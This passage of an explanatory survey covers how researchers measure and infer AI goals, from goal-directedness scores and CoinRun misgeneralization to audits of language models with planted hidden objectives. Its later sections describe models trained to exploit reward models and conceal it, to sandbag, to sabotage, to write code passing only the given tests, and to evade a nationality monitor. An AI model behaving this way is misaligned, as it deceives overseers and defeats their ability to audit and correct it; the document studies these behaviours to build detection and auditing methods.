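MEG(π, U) = max over β of the expected sum of [log π_β(action | situation) − log(1/n)]

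Here n is the number of available actions and π_β is the soft-optimal policy for U. The number β is the inverse of the temperature in the tea and coffee example, so a higher β means more consistent choices. The expectation is over the system's actual behaviour, and the sum is over its decisions.

Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. With the best β, the predicted probability is also 80%, and the average log probability of the mouse's choice is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options. A mouse that always avoided it would score the same, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can instead give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance.

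An observer who doesn't know the utility function can search a class of them for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. A utility that the system can't affect always scores zero. But if the utility may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the class then includes the twitching robot's utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend leaving actions out of the utility function, and say that scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. Leaving actions out isn't enough if the state contains a record of past actions. In the two-room house with a random starting room, adding the lamp raises the score of "always switch" from zero to the maximum.

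MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. An optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when it was a strip of four. Many policies can reach a large goal, so success provides less evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When the researchers searched for the utility that best predicted the agent's moves, the scores stayed between 32 and 35 for every goal size. With a large goal, the agent always headed for the nearest part, so a utility with value only on those squares predicted its moves better than the reward it had maximized.

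### Allowing for ability

A system may fail to reach a goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing performance with what the system's abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

Suppose a language model steers a robot through a maze to some cheese. Random moves succeed in 10% of runs. Separate tests of how well the model reads maps and follows routes imply that it could succeed in 60%, but it succeeds in only 35%. Its score is its actual gain over random moves divided by the gain it could achieve, or (35 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.5. If it succeeded in 60% of runs, it would score 1 despite failing in the other 40%.

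Everitt and colleagues used toy blocks instead of a maze. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers first tested how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers that a builder making the same estimation errors would choose.

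Most of the eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tested in the spring of 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models, not just one task.

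The prompt states the goal before the test begins, so nobody can choose a goal afterwards to fit the behaviour. If the model's actions can't affect the result, the numerator and denominator are both zero and the score is undefined. But the method assumes that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. A model that made equally little effort on both would seem less able than it was, and its score would be too high. A low score could also reflect a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

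### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, and their reason applies to all four scores. Before calculating a score, someone has to choose the possible goals, the variables those goals may depend on, and a formal model of the environment. Different choices can give the same system a different score.

Rajcic and Søgaard's example of a maze without cheese shows how much depends on interpretation. MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero for any mouse in this maze, which seems right. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so a wandering mouse is as directed towards cheese as any mouse in that maze could be. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that the mouse falls into whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse can affect its utility depends on whether the modeller treats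 falling in from the left and from the right as different outcomes.

It is also unclear how specific the mouse's goal is, because an observer can always add another condition, such as wanting the cheese now and not later. The grid with the cliff has the same problem, since the best-fitting goal was narrower than the one the policy was designed for.

Other agents make the modelling harder still. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The mouse that walked away may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the best response depends on which. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's reasoning, including the other's reasoning about it. Game theory can handle small cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations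 of several agents, instead of scoring single systems.

One of Orseau and colleagues' own results supports this argument. They tested a path that heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. The device explanation scored 64.5, where lower is better. The agent explanation scored 92.1 when agents had to keep the same goal throughout, and 30.3 when they could change goals. Changing only the list of permitted agents therefore turned a very high probability of a device into a very high probability of an agent.

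The best reply is that these scores depend on the observer but are not arbitrary. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative in the title of their paper. Two observers who agree on the goals, the variables and the environment will calculate the same score, and the system's behaviour can make that score low. Some disagreements also fade as evidence accumulates. An observer who was initially 99% sure that the system was a device would give odds of more than 9 to 1 that it was an agent after seeing it go straight to the balloon.

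Experiments can also narrow down the goal. If the mouse runs just as eagerly to a new piece of cheese, it wasn't after the original piece in particular. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but most won't matter for a given purpose. For example, someone who wants to keep mice out of a kitchen doesn't need to know whether they prefer cheddar. With two mice, an observer can treat the second as part of the first one's environment and measure how well "it wants the cheese" predicts the first mouse's behaviour. This avoids having to solve the game between them, though the prediction may fail if the second mouse changes its strategy.

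The reply works less well for the list of goals than for the prior, because evidence can never favour a goal that isn't on the list. An observer who draws up the list after watching the system can get almost any verdict. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to treating the scores as useful tools if researchers make the assumptions explicit and use the scores only in suitable settings. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "objective".

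### GPT-OSS-20B in a maze

Arghal and colleagues tested a language model's behaviour and also examined its internals. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to dense mazes. They used ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and density, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

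The model made more mistakes on harder grids. About 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. In open grids every move was optimal, compared with 67% in the densest mazes. The researchers then rotated, reflected or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's success rate or its share of optimal moves. This counts against explanations such as a habit of moving right, which would have helped on some versions and hurt on others.

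Keys had a larger effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed and the key left in place, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In a third set of grids, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model collected the key in 67% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key.

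The hypothesis that the model wants to reach the goal square predicts most but not all of its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from text about games that keys mean progress. The prompt may also have contributed, because it included an explanation of how keys and doors work, with emphasis on the need to pick up the key before opening the door. Testing a prompt in which the key is described as worthless would help to separate these explanations.

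### What the activations add

A model may make a wrong move because it is pursuing the wrong goal or because its internal map of the grid is wrong. Its behaviour alone doesn't always show which. Arghal and colleagues therefore tried to read the model's map from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. They trained a probe, in this case a small neural network, to predict from the activations and a square's coordinates whether that square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

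The probe was right about 70% of the time, and reached 76% on 11 by 11 grids. A simpler linear probe was right only 39% of the time on those grids, so the information seems to be present in a complicated form. The recovered maps were blurred, usually marking several squares around the true position of the agent or the goal, and they often missed walls. The most likely square was on average less than two steps from the right one.

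Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves on each recovered map. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were optimal on the recovered map. They take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

This is plausible, but the figure needs a baseline. Two of the four directions are often equally good, so a move that is wrong in the real grid has a fair chance of being right on an inaccurate map by luck. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid (87%) better than the recovered map (82.5%). Of the moves that were wrong on the recovered map, between 61% and 87% were right in the real grid, depending on its size. The model apparently used information that the probe missed. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improved the fit, but some improvement is expected when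 more moves can count as correct.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about the grid and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about moves the model has not yet made, although guessing is a weak comparison because real routes contain long straight stretches. After reasoning, the next few moves were easier to recover, but the map and the later moves were harder.

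These results address the freedom to choose beliefs and goals together. An observer who can read a system's map from its activations can hold that map fixed, instead of adjusting it until the behaviour looks optimal, and test whether the system's moves suit the proposed goal. The evidence against copied goals is more limited. A model may represent the goal's location without pursuing it, since a model asked only to describe the grid might represent that location too.

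Probes also detect only what researchers train them to detect. This one had no category for keys, so it can't reveal whether the model treats a useless key as something worth collecting. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and their probes could not identify a network's task from its raw weights. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. Arghal and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because their probes recovered maps and moves from activations and were not used to find a goal in the weights.

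The information that a probe recovers may also have no effect on the model's decisions. To check this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer did change it, but when those activations come from the part of the prompt that describes the grid, this is close to showing the model a different grid. The evidence would be more convincing if moving only the goal on the model's internal map made the model head for the new position.

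## Ascribed goals tested in changed environments and by audit

Reading a network's activations is one way to choose between goals that fit its past behaviour equally well. Another is to change the environment so that the goals imply different actions. A well-known early example used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

### Moving the coin

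Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play this game. The character started on the left, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The only way to earn points was to touch the coin, which gave 10 points and ended the level. A program generated many different levels, so the network could not succeed by memorizing a route. The goals "get the coin" and "go to the end" fitted its behaviour equally well, just as two goals fitted the robot whose charging stations were all red.

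When the researchers put the coin in random places, the character generally ignored it and carried on skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, where a system keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

Measuring how often the agent got the coin would have partly hidden the failure. In a retest described in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent still got the coin in 59% of the altered levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, since a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

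Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the network much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

Moving the coin left more than one explanation for the character's behaviour. The character might have been moving right, or it might have been heading for the wall where the coin used to be. To distinguish between these, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

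The system also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and helps train the component that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was just left of the wall, and a visible coin did not change them significantly. Someone who inferred the goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the character would stop at the wall.

Other explanations also fit this behaviour. The character might want the coin but be certain that it lies further to the right, or it might want the coin but be unable to recognize it in an unfamiliar place. It might also have no goal, only a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles.

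Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to distinguish goals from habits, but they calculated it only for a small grid, not for CoinRun. On the grid, a policy that went to the goal's old position had a more than 99.9% probability of being an agent, while one that got stuck when it started from a new square had a 7% probability. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose.

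A changed environment can also reveal a preference that the training reward did not determine. Langosco and colleagues trained another network to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. The network went to the gem 89% of the time. Its behaviour in training was consistent with valuing either colour or shape, so only the new maze could show which one it would follow.

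### When the goal is known but the choice is not

An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do after its environment changes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, under assumptions that make prediction easier. They assume that the agent has a model of the world and takes the action with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume that the observer can see the utility of each outcome, and that the agent is right about the effects of all its actions in the training environment.

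In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart in advance. Now suppose the AI has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The table shows which treatments would make each type recover, according to two models that the AI might have:

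| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Training (both models) | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | Healthy | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 3 | Unhealthy | B only | Neither | A only |
| 4 | Unhealthy | A only | B only | A only |
| 5 | Unhealthy | Neither | B only | A only |
| **Recovery with A** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
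| **Recovery with B** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The two models make the same predictions about everything that happens in training, where B is the better choice. With the drug, an AI that has model 1 will still choose B, while one that has model 2 will switch to A. No amount of behaviour in training can show which model the AI has.

Bellot and colleagues calculate how far the AI could favour each treatment over the other. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who already had healthy blood pressure, and among them B cures everyone and A cures half. The AI could believe anything about the remaining 60%. In the worst case for B, it cures none of them and A cures them all, so B's recovery rate is 40% and A's is 80%, which makes B's advantage −0.4. In the worst case for A, its recovery rate is 20% and B's is 100%, which makes A's advantage −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so the observer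 can't rule out either choice.

An observer can rule out an action exactly when some other action's worst case is better than its best case. If the treatments do not affect blood pressure and the AI knows nothing else about the patient, this condition is

q × a > q × b + (1 − q)

Here q is the share of training cases in which the variable already had its new value. In those cases, the better action succeeds at rate a, and the action we hope to rule out succeeds at rate b. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.4 and the right-hand side is 0.8. If 70% of patients had started with healthy blood pressure, the two sides would be 0.7 and 0.65, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. The condition cannot hold if q is one half or less.

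This assumes everyone knows what the change is. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, its past behaviour rules out nothing. Seeing the AI in several environments can narrow the possible choices, as it did for inferring rewards.

Weaker assumptions widen the range. Suppose the AI pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with the official one in at least 90% of the cases where the official one records a recovery. The two bounds then fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, both bounds are −1, which provides no information.

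Some beliefs never affect behaviour in training. For example, an AI might believe that its patients would have done better or worse if they had belonged to a different ethnic group. If 70% of one group recovers, the AI could believe that anywhere from none to all of these patients would have recovered as members of the other group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's decisions and the results of those decisions cannot narrow this range, so an observer cannot tell from them whether the AI considers its treatment fair in this sense.

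These bounds cover every model of the world that fits the data, including very strange ones. A trained network may be more predictable. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to change what the CoinRun network learned, although 2% is far too small to satisfy the condition above. Predicting this result would require knowing how such networks tend to generalize, which researchers can learn only by testing them.

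### Recovering motives and moral outlooks

Researchers can measure how well behaviour reveals an agent's goals if they assign the goals themselves. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) had the language model Llama-3.1-8B play 36 characters in a grid world. Each character had one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". Starace and Soule call the outlooks belief systems, but the outlooks are closer to values than to beliefs about the state of the world.

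Classifiers were trained to identify a character's motive and moral outlook from its behaviour, using about 10,000 games with 1.2 million steps in total. They identified the motive in 98% to 100% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The best classifier identified the moral outlook in only 34% of cases, compared with 11% for guessing.

Starace and Soule explain that a motive directly affects how often a character does certain things, such as collecting treasure. A moral outlook is harder to recognize because one action can have many causes. A character who helps a stranger may be kind, expect a favour in return, or want an ally. The classifier recognized chaotic evil characters 59% of the time but lawful neutral ones only 23% of the time.

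The result for motives is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that a policy fits any reward, because the classifiers had only four motives to choose from and had thousands of labelled examples of how a character with each motive behaves. An observer of an unfamiliar AI system has neither a short list of possible motives nor labelled examples of each.

The result for outlooks may understate how much behaviour can reveal, because the labels record the outlook the researchers assigned Llama, not how well it played the part. One chaotic evil character was offered power over helpless prisoners but instead reported the abuse to the authorities. Starace and Soule think Llama's safety training is a likely reason. The classifiers also did worse when a different language model played the characters, so the classifiers had partly learned Llama's way of acting.

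### A language model with a planted objective

An audit is a harder test because the investigators don't get a short list of possible goals. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it. The objective was to exploit flaws in the reward models that score replies during training.

They planted it in three stages. First, they trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is out of place. They then trained the model to act on most of these biases, and finally to conceal what it was doing.

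Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B. They left five of the biases out of the second stage, so the model had read about them but had not been trained to act on them. The second stage still made the model exploit these five more often.

This is good evidence that the model had learned something more general than a list of habits. Training it to put chocolate in recipes would not by itself make it mention colours when writing in Spanish, one of the five held-out biases. The hypothesis that it does what it believes reward models like does predict this behaviour. The researchers had planted the relevant beliefs themselves, so they could not invent beliefs afterwards to fit the behaviour. The model might have learned to imitate some of the biases from the documents alone, but that does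 not easily explain why the held-out ones became more common later.

Three of the four teams found the original model's objective. The model's training in concealment had covered only its own replies, so two of the methods made it write other text. Samples revealed something about the biases 1.2% of the time when the model wrote the user's next message, and 11.4% of the time when it continued a description of an assistant's strange behaviour. Researchers also studied the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into features that people can try to interpret.

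Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator solved the same audit in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, and combining the findings of many investigators raised the figure to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the model's training data mattered most. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic also used this audit to develop the investigator.

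The replicated model was harder to expose. After being trained to conceal its objective, it almost never revealed it, even when it wrote the user's messages. Sheshadri and colleagues found one internal feature that was active both on the documents about reward models and when the model exploited several different biases, such as adding unnecessary decimal places or recommending films. But the feature was also active on chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

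In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared this model with the version of Llama it came from. They ran both on ordinary web text and recorded which words the altered model was more likely to predict, even where those words were irrelevant. The words that stood out most often included "AI", "chocolate", "decimal" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the biases. The researchers could connect such words to at least a third of the 52 biases.

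This would give an auditor a good start, but the connections are easier to make for someone who already has the list of biases. An auditor who saw the word "chocolate" might ask the model for recipes, but the word would not reveal that the model adds chocolate to get a higher score from a reward model. The method also requires access to the model from before the objective was planted.

### Many planted behaviours

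Testing an auditing method on one planted objective can't show whether it works in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) therefore made 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

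An AI investigator questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another language model to write many texts for the questioned model to continue, raised the success rate to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internals generally helped less.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of model best represents the difficulty of auditing future systems. Their models may also be unusually easy to audit, because a single planted behaviour leaves clearer traces than a goal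 that emerges gradually during training.

Some of the successes in *AuditBench* came from finding a situation that exposed the behaviour, as moving the coin did. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treating everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed it. When a tool made the model write users' messages, the model often wrote as someone who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts.

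Evidence did not always lead to the right guess. One model hid its failure to solve programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A tool found internal features related to programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Another tool altered models' activations to make them more honest, but these models often confessed to faults they did not have. The researchers could tell these confessions were false only because they knew which faults they had planted.

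An audit should therefore include some harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an AI auditor examine five models. They identified the three trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Kocher and colleagues describe a different exercise, in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly.

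### When there is no known answer

A company that audits a new model for commercial use has no list of planted behaviours to check its findings against. Smith and colleagues describe how this affects deception detectors, which are supposed to recognize when an AI system is trying to create a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest to measure a detector's accuracy.

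Behaviour that looks deceptive can be a habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet and then play in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, habit is the more likely explanation.

Role-play causes a similar problem. Researchers often get language models to deceive by placing them in fictional scenarios that encourage it, but a model that plays a liar may only be following instructions. Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may not be a lie.

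Wrong labels can make a poor detector look good. Suppose researchers label 100 conversations as strategic deception, but 80 of the 100 are really role-play. If a detector flags 90 of the conversations, including all 80 role-plays, it has found only half of the 20 real cases.

Training a model to deceive does not fully solve this, because researchers who know which behaviour they trained may still not know whether the model intends to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to assess loan applications. It was rewarded for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The model might have planned to fool the monitor or acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities.

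Smith and colleagues recommend changing a model's beliefs in closely related scenarios and measuring how its actions change. In the loan example, researchers could tell the model that nobody is monitoring its summaries. If it began to mention nationality openly, this would suggest that it had been hiding the reason for its decisions. If it kept using the same critical language, that language would more likely be a reflex, although the model might not believe the researchers.
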